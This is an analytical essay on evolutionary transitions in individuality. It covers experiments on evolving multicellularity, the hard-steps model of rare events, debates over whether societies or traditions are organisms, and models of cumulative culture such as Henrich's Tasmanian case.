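Yeast may evolve multicellularity unusually easily, since many of its fungal relatives grow as many-celled filaments. The single-celled green alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* has no known many-celled ancestor, but Ratcliff, Herron and colleagues (2013) found in *Experimental evolution of an alternating uni- and multicellular life cycle* that it too evolved clusters under selection for settling. These clusters reproduced by releasing single swimming cells. The single-cell stage appeared so early that it can't have evolved as a defence against cheats, although it would work as one.

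In nature, predators that can swallow a single cell but not a clump could favor multicellularity. In a later experiment, biologists kept the same alga with *Paramecium*, a microbe that filters its food from the water. Two of five populations evolved multicellular forms within about 750 generations, while populations without the predator evolved none. *Constraints on the G1/S transition pathway may favor selection of multicellularity as a passenger phenotype* (2026) suggests that multicellularity may evolve without being useful in itself. In yeast with a defect in the timing of cell division, snowflake clusters outcompeted single cells over more than 100 generations in cultures that the experimenters only grew and diluted.

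How a group forms affects how selection acts on it. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* compares snowflake yeast with "floc" yeast, whose separate cells stick together, in 40 populations over 24 weeks. Settling speed rose twelvefold in the floc and only 1.3-fold in the snowflakes. But as Hamilton's rule would predict, most of the floc's gain in overall fitness came from faster-growing cells, while the snowflakes' gain came mainly from traits of the group.

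However, starting from a single founder does not protect a group from cheats that arrive from outside. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* reports that clusters evolved in all ten populations of the dairy yeast *Kluyveromyces lactis* within about 70 generations, and that single-celled free-riders persisted alongside them. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis through frequency-dependent physical interactions* (2026) describes one such free-riding lineage. Its cells attach to clusters and sink with them, yet grow faster than the cells that formed the clusters. A group therefore needs a way to keep out outside cells as well as a way to deal with its own mutants.

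In 2014, Katrin Hammerschmidt and colleagues tried using cheats as a way for groups of cells to reproduce. The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* can form a mat on the surface of its broth, where there is plenty of oxygen, if its cells produce glue. Cheats are mutants that produce no glue. They weaken the mat, but they can also swim away and start another. The experimenters selected mats that persisted and left descendants. In one treatment, the mats reproduced through the cheats, which served as a crude equivalent of eggs or sperm. In the other, the experimenters removed the cheats. A genetic switch between the two kinds of cell evolved only in the first treatment, where the mats became more successful while their cells grew less well.

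Hammerschmidt and colleagues interpret this result as group fitness separating from cell fitness, much as Michod's account predicts. Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, including Hammerschmidt, were later more critical of that language in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (2022). The arithmetic supports them. If the average group keeps a steady size, a population with twice as many groups has twice as many cells, so in the long run cells and groups must multiply at the same rate. The decline seen in the experiment was in the cells' short-term growth. It is safer to say that cells lose the ability to succeed apart from the group, which is also all that the calculation with specialists showed.

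### How often it has happened

Multicellularity has evolved independently at least 25 times, according to an estimate in Scientific American's *Test Tube Yeast Evolve Multicellularity*. Complex multicellularity, with large bodies and specialized tissues, is rarer. Mills and colleagues count at least five living lineages that have it, including animals, land plants and mushroom-forming fungi. Clumps of cells evidently evolve easily, but most lineages that formed them never developed complex bodies.

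Eusociality has also evolved repeatedly, with separate origins in ants, termites, several groups of bees and wasps, and the naked mole-rat. The number of origins depends on the definition. Boomsma requires workers that develop irreversibly into a different form from the queen, which excludes species whose helpers could still become breeders.

The eukaryotic cell has only one known origin, and every lineage with complex multicellularity descends from it. So the transitions that recurred most clearly joined relatives, while the most consequential merger of unrelated organisms seems to have happened once. This doesn't establish a general rule, because other mergers of unrelated organisms have recurred. Aphids, for example, depend on bacteria that live inside them.

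Vermeij (2006), in *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations*, argued that many innovations seem to have evolved only once because the other lineages that had them died out. He compared 23 supposedly unique innovations with 55 that had evolved repeatedly, as UC Davis' *Life, the Remake* reports. Most of the supposedly unique ones were more than half a billion years old. He also found that among lineages that had acquired a repeated innovation fairly recently and had left fossils, 50 to 75 percent contained five species or fewer. Lineages that small can easily die out, and after a billion years no trace of them may remain.

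Biologists long believed that only the ancestors of plants and algae had turned a captured cyanobacterium into a permanent, photosynthetic part of the cell. They then found that an amoeba, *Paulinella chromatophora*, had done something very similar with a different cyanobacterium 90 to 140 million years ago. Mills and colleagues point out that only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If a similarly small group had died out a billion years ago, nobody would suspect that photosynthesis had evolved in that group too.

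Vermeij shows that lost origins would be hard to detect, but not that there were any, and nobody has found an equivalent of *Paulinella* for the eukaryotic cell. There is also evidence that history limits what can recur. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* discusses Vermeij's study alongside work by Conte and colleagues, who found that the longer ago two species diverged, the less likely they are to adapt through the same genetic changes. Both findings can be right, because two lineages can reach the same result through different genes.

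### Whether rare events were improbable

The strongest case for treating such events as flukes comes from physics. In 1983 Brandon Carter noted that humans had appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's ten billion years of steady burning. He saw no reason why the time evolution takes should be related to the lifetime of a star. If intelligent life usually took much less than ten billion years to evolve, he argued, it should have appeared earlier on Earth. If it usually takes far longer, most planets never produce it, and the few that do tend to produce it late.

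This became the "hard-steps" model. Suppose that intelligence requires n steps, each with an average waiting time much longer than the time available. The chance of completing them all by time t is then roughly proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that succeed before a deadline T, the share that have succeeded by time t is therefore (t/T)ⁿ, and the average time of success is

T × n/(n + 1)

In Carter's model, the last hard step occurs on average halfway through the available time if there is one step, and four fifths of the way through if there are four. Carter proposed one or two steps, but later climate models give the biosphere only another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. On that schedule, humans appeared 70 to 80 percent of the way through, which fits two to four steps. Writers since Carter have most often proposed the origin of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, the eukaryotic cell, animal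 multicellularity and *Homo sapiens*. The model also predicts that hard steps should be spaced fairly evenly, and the gaps between these five differ only by a factor of two or three.

Mills and colleagues think there may have been no hard steps. They agree with Vermeij that some events may only look unique. Others may have happened only once because the first lineage to succeed took the available niche and kept later ones out. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* (2026) makes this case for the two known ways living things capture energy from light. Together, these use nearly all the opportunities that light offers, so a third would face established competitors even if it could arise easily. A successful lineage may also destroy the conditions that allowed it to begin. Oxygen from photosynthesis, for instance, ended the chemical conditions in which life probably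 started.

Mills and colleagues explain the timing by the history of oxygen in the atmosphere. Oxygen became a lasting part of the air only 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and neither eukaryotic cells nor animals could have evolved without some. People need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the air has reliably contained that much for only about the last 9 percent of Earth's history. On this view, humans evolved late because Earth was not habitable for them earlier.

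A lack of oxygen can explain why something did not happen earlier, but it explains less well why it took so long once there was enough oxygen. The air had been breathable for people for some 400 million years before humans appeared. Mills and colleagues accept that they haven't refuted the hard-steps model and suggest testing it by studying the atmospheres of other planets. If the early steps are easy, oxygen-rich air should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

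Animal multicellularity is an odd entry on the list of candidates because multicellularity has evolved so often. Those who include it point out that animal cells can swallow other cells, while plant and fungal cells can't because they have walls. That difference is real, but almost any event is unique if described narrowly enough. Anyone who claims that a transition happened only once needs to say how broadly they define it and why.

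Vermeij's explanation based on age doesn't apply to *Homo sapiens*, because human language is recent. Live Science noted that language was the exception among his unique innovations, which were otherwise ancient. Mills and colleagues suggest that humanlike intelligence may have evolved several times among our close relatives and that our species then took over the niche. Researchers still dispute whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction. If they did, human intelligence looks unique partly because modern humans eliminated their competitors. Cannell's reason for saying "once" is quite different.

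## Whether human society is an organism in the same sense

By the replication criterion, people haven't merged as cells did, because they can still reproduce outside any particular society. Someone who moves from Lyon to Montreal can have children there, while a liver cell can't leave its body and reproduce in another one. But societies resemble bodies in other ways, and some scientists think the resemblance is close enough for society, or something within it, to count as a new individual.

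| In a body | In a society | Where the match holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | Person | Both specialize and rely on others for food and protection | A person can change jobs, leave, and have children elsewhere |
| Chemical signal | Language | Both coordinate parts that aren't in contact | Cells respond to a signal in a few fixed ways, while people can argue, lie or say something new |
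| Genome | Shared culture | Both carry information that guides the parts and outlasts them | Nearly all cells carry the same genome, while each person learns a different part of the culture, some of it from abroad |
| Germ line | No counterpart | A few groups, such as monks, leave having children to others | Almost any adult may have children, and no caste does it for everyone else |
| Immune system | Law and police | Both act against parts that exploit the rest | Police and judges have interests of their own, and offenders can still have descendants |
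| Birth of a new body | A society splits or founds a colony | The new society starts with much of the old one's culture | It happens rarely and follows no regular life cycle |

Society's lack of a germ line matters because a germ line ties a cell's interests to the body's. A liver cell's genes survive through the body's eggs or sperm, but a tax inspector isn't closely related to most taxpayers and can have children of her own. Women and men divide the work of raising children to some extent, but in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, Nejad Kourki (2025) considers this hardly comparable to a germ line or a hive's queen.

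However, not every merger needs a germ line. Both partners in the eukaryotic cell kept reproducing and lost only the ability to do so separately, an ability people still have.

A modern state is a hard case for all the positions in this debate. France has a border, a police force, a national school curriculum and tens of millions of people who depend on one another for food, electricity and medicine. It looks far more like an organism than a crowd does, but its citizens can leave.

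### Whether anything controls a society

Turchin's "super-being" is a society that culture controls by steering how its members think. *Selection of Organization at the Social Level* (Heylighen and Campbell, 1995) describes the opposing view of William Powers, who founded a theory of behaviour called perceptual control theory. Powers required a control system to have a goal, a sensor, a comparator that detects any gap between the goal and what is sensed, and an effector that acts on that gap. He thought people meet this definition but societies don't, because a society has no unified goal or common perceptions.

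Speed cameras in France suggest that this denial is too strong. The government sets a limit, the camera measures a car's speed, a computer compares the two, and a driver who exceeds the limit gets a fine. Powers could reply that individual people chose the limit for their own reasons, but a thermostat is a control system even though someone chooses its setting.

A different problem for Turchin's view is that the culture that steers French people extends beyond France. A physicist in Lyon probably shares more of her working ideas with colleagues in Osaka than with her neighbours. Turchin could accept this, since his super-being is humanity as a whole. But there is only one humanity, so natural selection can't favour well-organized humanities over badly organized ones. Heylighen and Campbell doubt his forecast of a world government for much the same reason.

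Their position lies between the two. They define social control broadly, as any constraint that makes people act more for the benefit of their group than they otherwise would. Human groups clearly have such constraints, so the question is why they work much less well than those in an ant colony.

Heylighen and Campbell answer that people who cooperate still compete with one another. Similar organisms need similar things, and competing for them can leave all of them worse off. Trees in a forest, for example, grow tall to escape one another's shade, but end up with the same average share of sunlight and trunks that are more likely to blow over. Cheating also benefits the cheater, as it does among cells. Most worker ants gain little from cheating, but people can use a private advantage to have more children.

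Shared beliefs partly make up for the lack of shared genes. Heylighen and Campbell rely on conformist transmission, the tendency to adopt whatever most people in the group believe. Suppose 60 percent of a group's elders hold a belief, and each young person asks three elders at random and adopts the majority view. The belief's share rises to about 65 percent in the next generation and about 97 percent after five. In a neighbouring group that starts at 40 percent, it falls to about 3 percent over the same five generations. Members of each group become more alike while the groups become more different, so groups can compete through their beliefs.

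People who share beliefs still have separate families, so the conflict never ends. Heylighen and Campbell describe four ways of containing it. Neighbours watch one another and punish offenders, which works best where everyone meets face to face. Religion gives people a reason to behave when nobody is watching. Law can govern strangers, but no state can afford a police officer for every citizen, and people spend large sums looking for loopholes. Markets make it unprofitable to charge too much, but they need law and trust to ensure people keep their bargains.

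Heylighen and Campbell also use this scheme to explain the lavish royal tombs of early city-states. A ruler who buried a fortune with the dead showed that he really believed in an afterlife, which made its rewards and punishments more credible to everyone else. The explanation is ingenious, but a ruler who only wanted to look powerful might have built the same tombs. Part of their account also depends on biological group selection, which, as they acknowledge, most evolutionary biologists rejected at the time.

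Even so, their account fits France better than Turchin's or Powers's does. Neighbours, conscience, courts and prices all help control behaviour in France, but people still evade taxes. Both the people under these controls and the people who run them keep pursuing their own interests.

### Blurred boundaries and few offspring

Selection can act on a society only if the society is a distinct entity. McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, defines an entity as a set of parts that are well connected to one another and less well connected to anything else. Chocolates in a box stop being separate entities if they melt and run together. McShea thinks human groups blur together in a similar way, because one person may belong to a family, a tennis club and a school board whose memberships only partly overlap. A cell, by contrast, usually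 belongs to one tissue in one organ of one body.

McShea also discounts armies, because captains command sergeants but don't physically contain them. This reason seems weak. Platoons are parts of companies, which are parts of battalions, so military units nest about as neatly as any human groups do. The better objection is that soldiers have families outside the army and most eventually leave it.

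McShea also looks for the changes that mergers have caused in other species. A soldier ant has a soldier's body for life, whereas a human soldier can become a baker. Mitochondria lost many of their genes after they moved into their host, and cells in highly integrated bodies have fewer internal parts than free-living single cells. McShea finds little evidence of a similar loss in humans. He offers this as grounds for doubt rather than as a refutation, and he admits that his view of how people are connected is impressionistic. He also allows that human societies may have become individuals in their own way.

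McShea reports a more generous view from the evolutionary biologist Stephen Stearns, who suggested that humans began a transition but may have stalled when "group boundaries became fuzzy". This implies that the boundaries were once sharper, and some archaeological evidence supports that. *Did Human Culture Emerge in a Cultural Evolutionary Transition in Individuality?* (Davison, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis which found that stone for making tools moved mainly within small face-to-face groups until about 50,000 years ago. But the movement of stone is only indirect evidence of how people moved, and recent forager families often move between bands.

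France has fuzzy boundaries, with its dual citizens, cross-border commuters and European law. But nothing in the archaeological evidence suggests that people were ever close to losing the ability to reproduce outside their group. The term "stalled" therefore seems misleading, because it implies that they were on their way to becoming parts of a larger organism.

Stuart West and colleagues, also evolutionary biologists, set a stricter standard in 2015. They held that a group becomes an integrated organism only if it has cooperation, division of labour, communication, mutual dependence and negligible internal conflict. France meets the first four conditions but not the last, because any society that needs criminal courts has more than negligible conflict. Bourke uses a definition that also requires an individual to be physically discrete, which no state is.

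Nejad Kourki's main objection is that societies rarely reproduce. He and McShea distinguish three ways one thing can win out over another: lasting longer, growing larger and leaving more offspring. A grove of aspens, for example, can take over a hillside by spreading. But complex adaptations normally require reproduction, because selection needs many varied offspring to choose among. France has lasted for centuries and grew by absorbing its neighbours, but it has had few offspring for its age. The nearest equivalents are its former colonies, many of which kept much of its law and administration alongside their own languages and customs.

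Medieval monasteries came closer to reproducing in the biological sense. When a Cistercian abbey founded a new house in the twelfth century, it sent an abbot and twelve monks, who were to follow the same rule and use the same books. The abbot of the mother house inspected the daughter house every year. Within about a century, the order grew from one abbey to several hundred. Like worker ants, the monks were not supposed to have offspring. But the abbeys depended on outside families for recruits, so a daughter house inherited its way of life from the mother house without its monks being biological descendants of the monks there.

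### Traditions as the parts

Davison and colleagues propose that the new individual is a way of life, an integrated set of traditions they call a "sociont". People carry these traditions and benefit from them but remain separate organisms, rather like one partner in a symbiosis. The proposal is therefore compatible with people having children of their own.

The social protocell hypothesis compares early human groups with the first cells. Early cells were probably little more than bubbles with RNA molecules inside. When a bubble grew too large, it split, and each half received a similar mix of molecules. Chimpanzee communities are somewhat similar, in that traditions spread easily within a community but rarely between communities, and a community that grows too large tends to split into two roughly equal parts. If our early ancestors lived like this, each new community would have inherited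 a similar set of traditions.

This kind of inheritance can be reliable even if individuals copy one another badly. Suppose a community depends on five skills, ten people have each skill, and everyone joins one of two new communities at random. The chance that both communities get at least one person with a given skill is

1 − 2 × (½)¹⁰ = 99.8%

and the chance that both get all five skills is about 99 percent. If only three people have each skill, these figures fall to 75 percent and 24 percent. A community of specialists would therefore need some way to make sure that both halves got one of each. Davison and colleagues point out that specialized crafts appeared only very late in prehistory, so early groups seldom faced this problem.

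Selection would favour whole sets of traditions only if the traditions worked better together. Cracking nuts is just as useful to a chimpanzee whether or not its community also fishes for termites. But butchering a large animal with stone tools requires people to find suitable stone, make a cutting edge, get access to a carcass and cut it up, and each skill is of little use without the others. Davison and colleagues think the transition began with this way of getting meat about 2.5 million years ago, around the time our genus, *Homo*, appeared. They argue that groups kept benefiting from better organization when they exploited large carcasses, but not when they gathered the small, scattered foods of the rainforest.

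Davison and colleagues then apply seven criteria that biologists use to identify individuals, and conclude that human culture has come to meet six of them. It has boundaries, distinctive information, parts that don't work alone, adaptations of the whole and a division of labour among traditions, and selection acts on whole sets of traditions. It fails the seventh, uniform information, because knowing how to make a blade is different from knowing how to find a carcass. They expected this, because the eukaryotic cell also formed from unlike partners. Such a merger needs a way to restrain selfish parts. Chromosomes do this by making genes replicate together, and a structured upbringing may do something similar for culture, because a new custom has to fit in with the accepted ones before adults will teach it.

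The test was not very severe. Davison and colleagues used living chimpanzees as stand-ins for early human ancestors, and they acknowledge that direct evidence of differences between ancient communities is hard to obtain. They also treated the one failure as something their hypothesis predicted, which made the test easier to pass.

Nejad Kourki has a more basic objection. He thinks traditions are features of individuals or groups, much as hunting in packs is a feature of wolves, and that a bundle of features isn't an individual. This objection isn't decisive, because genes are also parts of organisms, and he counts the joining of genes into chromosomes as a standard case of a transition in individuality. If traditions copy themselves as genes do, they could join in a similar way.

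For a modern state, the problem is that traditions move too easily between sets. A society probably couldn't function with banks but no police, as Davison and colleagues argue, but it can adopt another society's institutions one at a time. The French civil code of 1804 became a model for law in Belgium, Italy and much of Latin America, which did not have to adopt the rest of French life. Bacteria also pick up one another's genes and remain individuals, but they copy their whole genome every time they divide, and a state has no equivalent moment. The hypothesis is therefore most plausible for small groups in the distant past, for which there is the least evidence.

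### Inheritance through culture

*Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* (Waring and Wood, 2021) reviews research on how genes and culture have shaped each other. It concludes that culture has more potential for adaptation than genes do, works mainly through organized groups, and increasingly bypasses genetic evolution. For example, where short-sighted people can buy spectacles, poor eyesight is less of a handicap, so selection against the genes that contribute to it is weaker. Waring and Wood describe culture's growing role as a transition in inheritance from genes to culture, which "entails" a transition in individuality from the person to the cultural group.

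Waring and Wood developed the idea further in a 2025 paper, whose preprint is titled *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*. According to Nautilus, they point out that survival now depends more on hospitals, schools and public health than on individual intelligence or genetics, and suggest that societies could become superorganisms that adapt through culture. They also propose ways to measure how fast the change is happening, so their theory is at least testable.

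ScienceAlert quotes Waring asking whether your genes or the country you live in matter more for your life. The answer depends on which people we compare. Country explains none of the differences among people within France, but much of the difference between them and people in a very poor country. A migrant to France gains access to its hospitals and schools, which shows how much a country matters, but also how easily a person can leave one society and join another.

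People can also live well without leaving many descendants. In France, as in many countries where people live longest, women on average have too few children to replace the population. This is good evidence that culture can override people's genetic interests, which supports Waring and Wood's argument about inheritance, but it doesn't show that groups have become the units that reproduce.

Their word "entails" is therefore too strong. Culture could turn groups into individuals if useful practices mostly stayed within the group that developed them and successful groups produced more daughter groups. But a method for making a vaccine can spread around the world, from person to person and laboratory to laboratory, without any country reproducing or anyone becoming part of a larger organism.

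Last (2015), in *Human Metasystem Transition (HMST) Theory*, applies Turchin's term to three human transitions, each combining a new energy source with a new medium of information. Hunting and language supported bands and tribes of 100 to 250 people, whereas great ape groups reach about 50 at most. Farming and writing supported chiefdoms and kingdoms, and eventually empires of up to 100 million people. Fossil fuels and the printing press supported the nation-state. Last suggests that renewable energy and the internet may support a fourth transition, to global organization.

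The pairs don't fit history very well. Last names the Inca Empire as one of his agricultural systems, but the Inca kept records on knotted cords and had no writing in the usual sense. Gutenberg's press came about three centuries before steam power transformed industry, although Last argues that printing reached its full effect only in the nineteenth century. *The economic superorganism in the complexity of evolution*, an essay by an economist, instead singles out grain farming as the change that created a new whole, and compares it to fungus farming by ants and termites. By Last's count, people began farming independently in seven places, so at least that part of his sequence happened more than once.

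Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, covers much of the same history and, according to Nejad Kourki, finds six transitions in it, from the first farming settlements to a global network. Carmel's criteria are how large a society is, how specialized its members are, and whether they can survive apart from it. He predicts that a society's control over its members will increase as the transition proceeds. In response, Nejad Kourki cites David Graeber and David Wengrow, who argued that some early cities were large and complex without much top-down control. The difference between three transitions and six also suggests that growing size and interdependence don't mark clear steps. A country such as France could be the latest stage on either list even though its people still have families of their own.

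Language, writing and printing all gave people new ways to pass on what they knew. Human culture is therefore clearly a change in inheritance. The case for a new individual fails for people and states, and remains speculative for the traditions of early human groups.

Multicellular life evolved many times, but this is very weak evidence about whether the human transition could happen again, because that transition only required people to learn from one another well enough for knowledge to build up.

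## The threshold at which culture accumulates

Cannell calls the point at which human knowledge began to build up "cultural criticality". In an online exchange about whether AI might make a sudden leap, he described it as an abrupt increase in the experience a brain can learn from. The amount went from roughly one lifetime's experience to an amount proportional to N × T, where N is presumably the number of people who share a culture and T is how long they have shared it. If a band of 150 people kept everything its members learned over 100 generations, it would have 15,000 lifetimes of experience to teach from.

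The name suggests a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits may cause others to split. The reaction dies out if each split causes fewer than one more on average, and grows if it causes more than one. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, describes the same kind of threshold using R, the average number of people to whom each infected person passes a disease. Kulveit thinks the most interesting event since the beginning of life was when R rose above 1 for cultural replicators, the ideas and habits that spread from brain to brain. Ideas could then vary and compete as genes do, but much faster, and this process led to such things as the use of fire, symbols and trade.

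But an R above 1 isn't enough for knowledge to accumulate. A catchy tune has an R above 1 until everybody knows it, and people may then forget it without having learned anything they can build on.

Quintin Pope argued in an essay that humans took off because they found a way around the loss of each generation's learning. Kulveit objected that many animals also pass on what they have learned, for instance by teaching or imitation, and none of them took off. He also pointed out that about a tenth of the neurons in some parts of a monkey's cortex respond both when the monkey acts and when it watches another animal do the same thing. He took this as evidence of a large capacity for learning by imitation, but monkeys imitate little, so the neurons may serve some other purpose. Pope replied that animals already pass on as much as these channels can carry, so each generation gets the same head start.

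### A model with a threshold and one without

Suppose that a share p of a group's knowledge survives from one generation to the next, and that each generation invents a fixed amount I. If K is the stock of knowledge, then

next K = pK + I

A larger stock means larger losses, so the stock grows only until people forget as much as they invent. It settles at

K = I/(1 − p)

If half of all knowledge survives (p = 0.5), the stock settles at 2I. At p = 0.9 it settles at 10I, and at p = 0.99 at 100I. The closer p is to 1, the more a small improvement in copying raises the stock, but the rise is smooth, with no threshold. This model fits Pope's animals with full channels and Kulveit's observation that a species can pass on a good deal of knowledge without accumulating more.

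Cannell's N × T fits this model less well. If everyone invents at the same rate, I is proportional to N, but the stock grows with time only until each generation forgets as much as it invents. At p = 0.9, the stock never exceeds ten generations' worth of inventions, however long the culture lasts. Knowledge would keep growing in proportion to N × T only if nobody forgot anything.

Now suppose that knowledge also helps people to invent, so that each unit of existing knowledge leads to g units of new knowledge per generation:

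next K = (p + g)K + I

Here p + g corresponds to Kulveit's R. If it is below 1, the stock settles at I/(1 − p − g), which is 20I when p = 0.90 and g = 0.05. If it is above 1, the stock grows without limit. With p = 0.90 and g = 0.12, the stock eventually grows by 2 percent a generation and doubles about every 35 generations, or nearly 900 years.

So in this model, a sharp threshold exists only if new inventions build on earlier ones. Better copying can take a culture across the threshold, but so can an equal improvement in g.

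Crossing a sharp threshold may not look abrupt to the people living through it. If both of these cultures start from nothing, the one below the threshold has about 8I after ten generations and the one above it has about 11I. After 100 generations, the first has 20I and the second has more than 300I. Cannell's word "abrupt" therefore describes how the eventual outcome depends on p and g, not how fast the change would happen.

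Kulveit doubts that the decisive change was a greater capacity to pass things on. He imagines a world in which repeating a particular string of 128 bits casts a spell that greatly increases the speaker's fitness. Our ancestors might have had ample capacity to teach each other such a spell but not yet discovered it. He also compares language to a modem, which lets an ordinary telephone wire carry far more data. An invention like that could have raised both p and g without changing the brain. He thinks nobody understands the human case well enough to choose between these explanations.

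### Copying, combining and forgetting

Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues (2008), in *Why does human culture increase exponentially?*, reached a similar conclusion about g. In their models, cultural transmission can't produce exponential growth unless culture also makes people more creative. They also suggest that creativity came first, because natural selection can't favour good copying when nobody knows anything worth copying. This is consistent with the simple model, where the stock is zero without invention, whatever the value of p.

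*The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) offers a reason why p might stay low in most species. Rough copying can evolve when learning for oneself is demanding and infrequent, and it works well when traits are simple and problems easy. The conditions that favour accurate copying may be harder to meet. That would answer part of Kulveit's objection, because animals could learn from one another all the time without ever being selected to do it accurately.

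Fidelity can matter a great deal even below the threshold. Suppose ten children in each generation try to learn a skill, and it disappears only if all ten fail. If each child has a 20 percent chance of success, the skill lasts about 9 generations on average. At 30 percent it lasts about 35 generations, and at 40 percent about 165. In another model by Enquist's group, the lifetime of a tradition also rises exponentially with fidelity. The group argued that long-lived traditions would give people more time to improve and combine them, but it didn't model that step.

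*Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) tests the argument in a simulation. A group starts with two of ten possible simple traits. At each of 5,000 steps, it either invents another simple trait, combines two traits it has, modifies one, or loses one, with less useful traits more likely to be lost. The simulation has no teachers or pupils, so the rate of loss stands in for fidelity.

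Culture accumulated only when the loss of traits made up 50 percent of all events or less, and accumulation increased sharply as that share fell from 50 to 40 percent. The loss rate alone explained 75 percent of the variation in how cumulative the cultures were. The rate of combination explained 30 percent, and the rate of inventing simple traits from scratch had no significant effect.

The figure of one half largely follows from the design. In the main runs the four probabilities add up to 1, so if loss has a probability above one half, the group loses traits more often than it gains them. In two of the runs, loss had a probability of 0.4 and the total rate of creation was the same. The number of traits took off in the run where combination and modification together had a probability of 0.5, but levelled off in the run where they had a probability of 0.3. This is probably because the simple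 traits run out. Once a group has all ten, it can add traits only by combining or modifying those it has, and at 0.3 this happens less often than loss. As in the simple model, therefore, culture accumulates only if creation that builds on existing traits outpaces loss.

In these runs, a lower loss rate also meant more creativity, so Lewis and Laland ran others in which the four rates varied independently. Loss still mattered most, but modification now had a larger effect than combination, so the ranking of those two is uncertain. The importance of fidelity is better established in models than in animals. Lewis and Laland wrote that nobody had measured the fidelity of different kinds of social learning or estimated its typical value in any species. We can say that p + g must exceed 1, but we can't say how close chimpanzees are to that threshold.

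### Henrich's model

The models so far leave out how many people there are to learn from. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made that number central to *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), which models how a single skill changes over time. In the model, everyone in a group of N learners tries to copy its most skilled member. For example, all the young people in a village might learn to make nets from the best net-maker. Most end up worse than she is, but a few do better, through luck or experiment. If at least one usually does better by enough, the next generation has a better teacher.

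Henrich describes the copying with two numbers, α and β. The most common result falls short of the teacher's skill by α, which is large for skills that are hard to learn. The results also vary, and β measures how much. Henrich assumes the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side.

With that distribution, the best of N people is on average β ln N better than the group's mean. The people who copy her fall short of her by α − 0.577β on average. Subtracting the shortfall from her lead gives the change in the group's average skill per generation:

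Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill improves if Δz is positive and decays if it is negative. Setting it to zero gives the critical population:

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

The critical population is about 616 learners if α/β = 7 and about 1,670 if α/β = 8. Variation in copying helps, because a group in which everyone makes the same mistakes never produces a pupil who surpasses the teacher. Nobody in Henrich's model copies exactly, and he points out that culture can accumulate without "replicators". This is a problem for Kulveit's version, since R is hard to define if nobody copies an idea exactly.

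A fall in population can make one skill decline while another keeps improving. If β = 1 and the number of learners drops from 4,000 to 1,000, a skill with α = 8 goes from improving by about 0.9 a generation to declining by about 0.5. An easier skill with α = 7 still improves, but more slowly than before.

### The Tasmanian case

Henrich built the model to explain why Tasmanians had so few kinds of tools. People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, Aboriginal Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Their neighbours across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, boomerangs, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes.

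Henrich reads the archaeology as showing that the Tasmanians once had some of these things and lost them. Bone tools go back at least 18,000 years on the island. At Rocky Cape there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago. By 4,000 years ago the ratio was one to fifteen, and by about 3,500 years ago there were no bone tools. Fish bones disappear from the record about 3,800 years ago, and Europeans later described the islanders' disgust at the thought of eating fish. Meanwhile stone tools became slightly finer, which fits the model because it allows easier skills to improve. Henrich starts with an estimated 4,000 islanders and excludes children, older people and whichever sex didn't practise a given craft, which leaves about 800 learners.

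Some archaeologists had argued that the changes were sensible. Grease might keep out the cold better than clothing, and seals might be a better food than fish. Henrich replies by pointing to the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a colder but otherwise similar place. They fished, sewed skins into capes and robes, and made bone-tipped arrows in a 14-step process. There were at least twice as many of them, and they kept in touch with larger groups to the north. This is a good answer to the claim that the climate made such tools useless, but a comparison between two places can't show that population caused the difference.

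Henrich also considers chance, since in a small group the only two people who know how to make something may die before teaching anyone. But if chance alone were at work, useful skills should also have come back, because people can reinvent them, and nobody on the island seems to have taken up fishing again in nearly 4,000 years. In his model people may reinvent a hard skill many times, but it fades each time because there are too few learners to maintain it. He admits that the fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals, in which case the puzzle is why the islanders never started fishing.

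Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute most of this history. They say bone points are the only kind of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up. People made them by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, all harder to make than bone points. If Henrich's model were right, bone points should have been among the last things they stopped making.

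This objection seems strong. Henrich's list is long largely because he compares Tasmania with the mainland, and he describes the items on it as things the Tasmanians had "likely lost, or never developed". The two sides also disagree about the objects that survived. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, while Henrich describes crude rafts that women towed by swimming beside them. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied later in 2016 in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They left the Tasmanian case for a separate paper, but added that little in the theory depends on it.

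### Whether people copy the best

Vaesen and colleagues also argue that the model works only because it assumes everyone copies the most skilled person. If people copy whatever most others do, or learn only from a parent, population size makes no difference to skill. If they copy at random, population size matters only within a certain range. Several studies of small-scale societies suggest that children learn mostly from their parents.

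Henrich had anticipated this in 2004. If people copy the best a share s of the time and their parents otherwise, his equation becomes

Δz = s[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

Change is slower, but the critical population stays the same, because s multiplies every term. Henrich and colleagues repeat this point in their reply and say that a little copying of successful people is enough.

However, the equation assumes that children learn from their parents without any average loss, since Δz is zero when s is zero. Henrich doesn't explain why parents should be so much easier to copy than experts. If copying a parent is just as lossy, the loss applies to everyone and only the benefit of finding the best teacher shrinks:

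Δz = −α + β(0.577 + s ln N)

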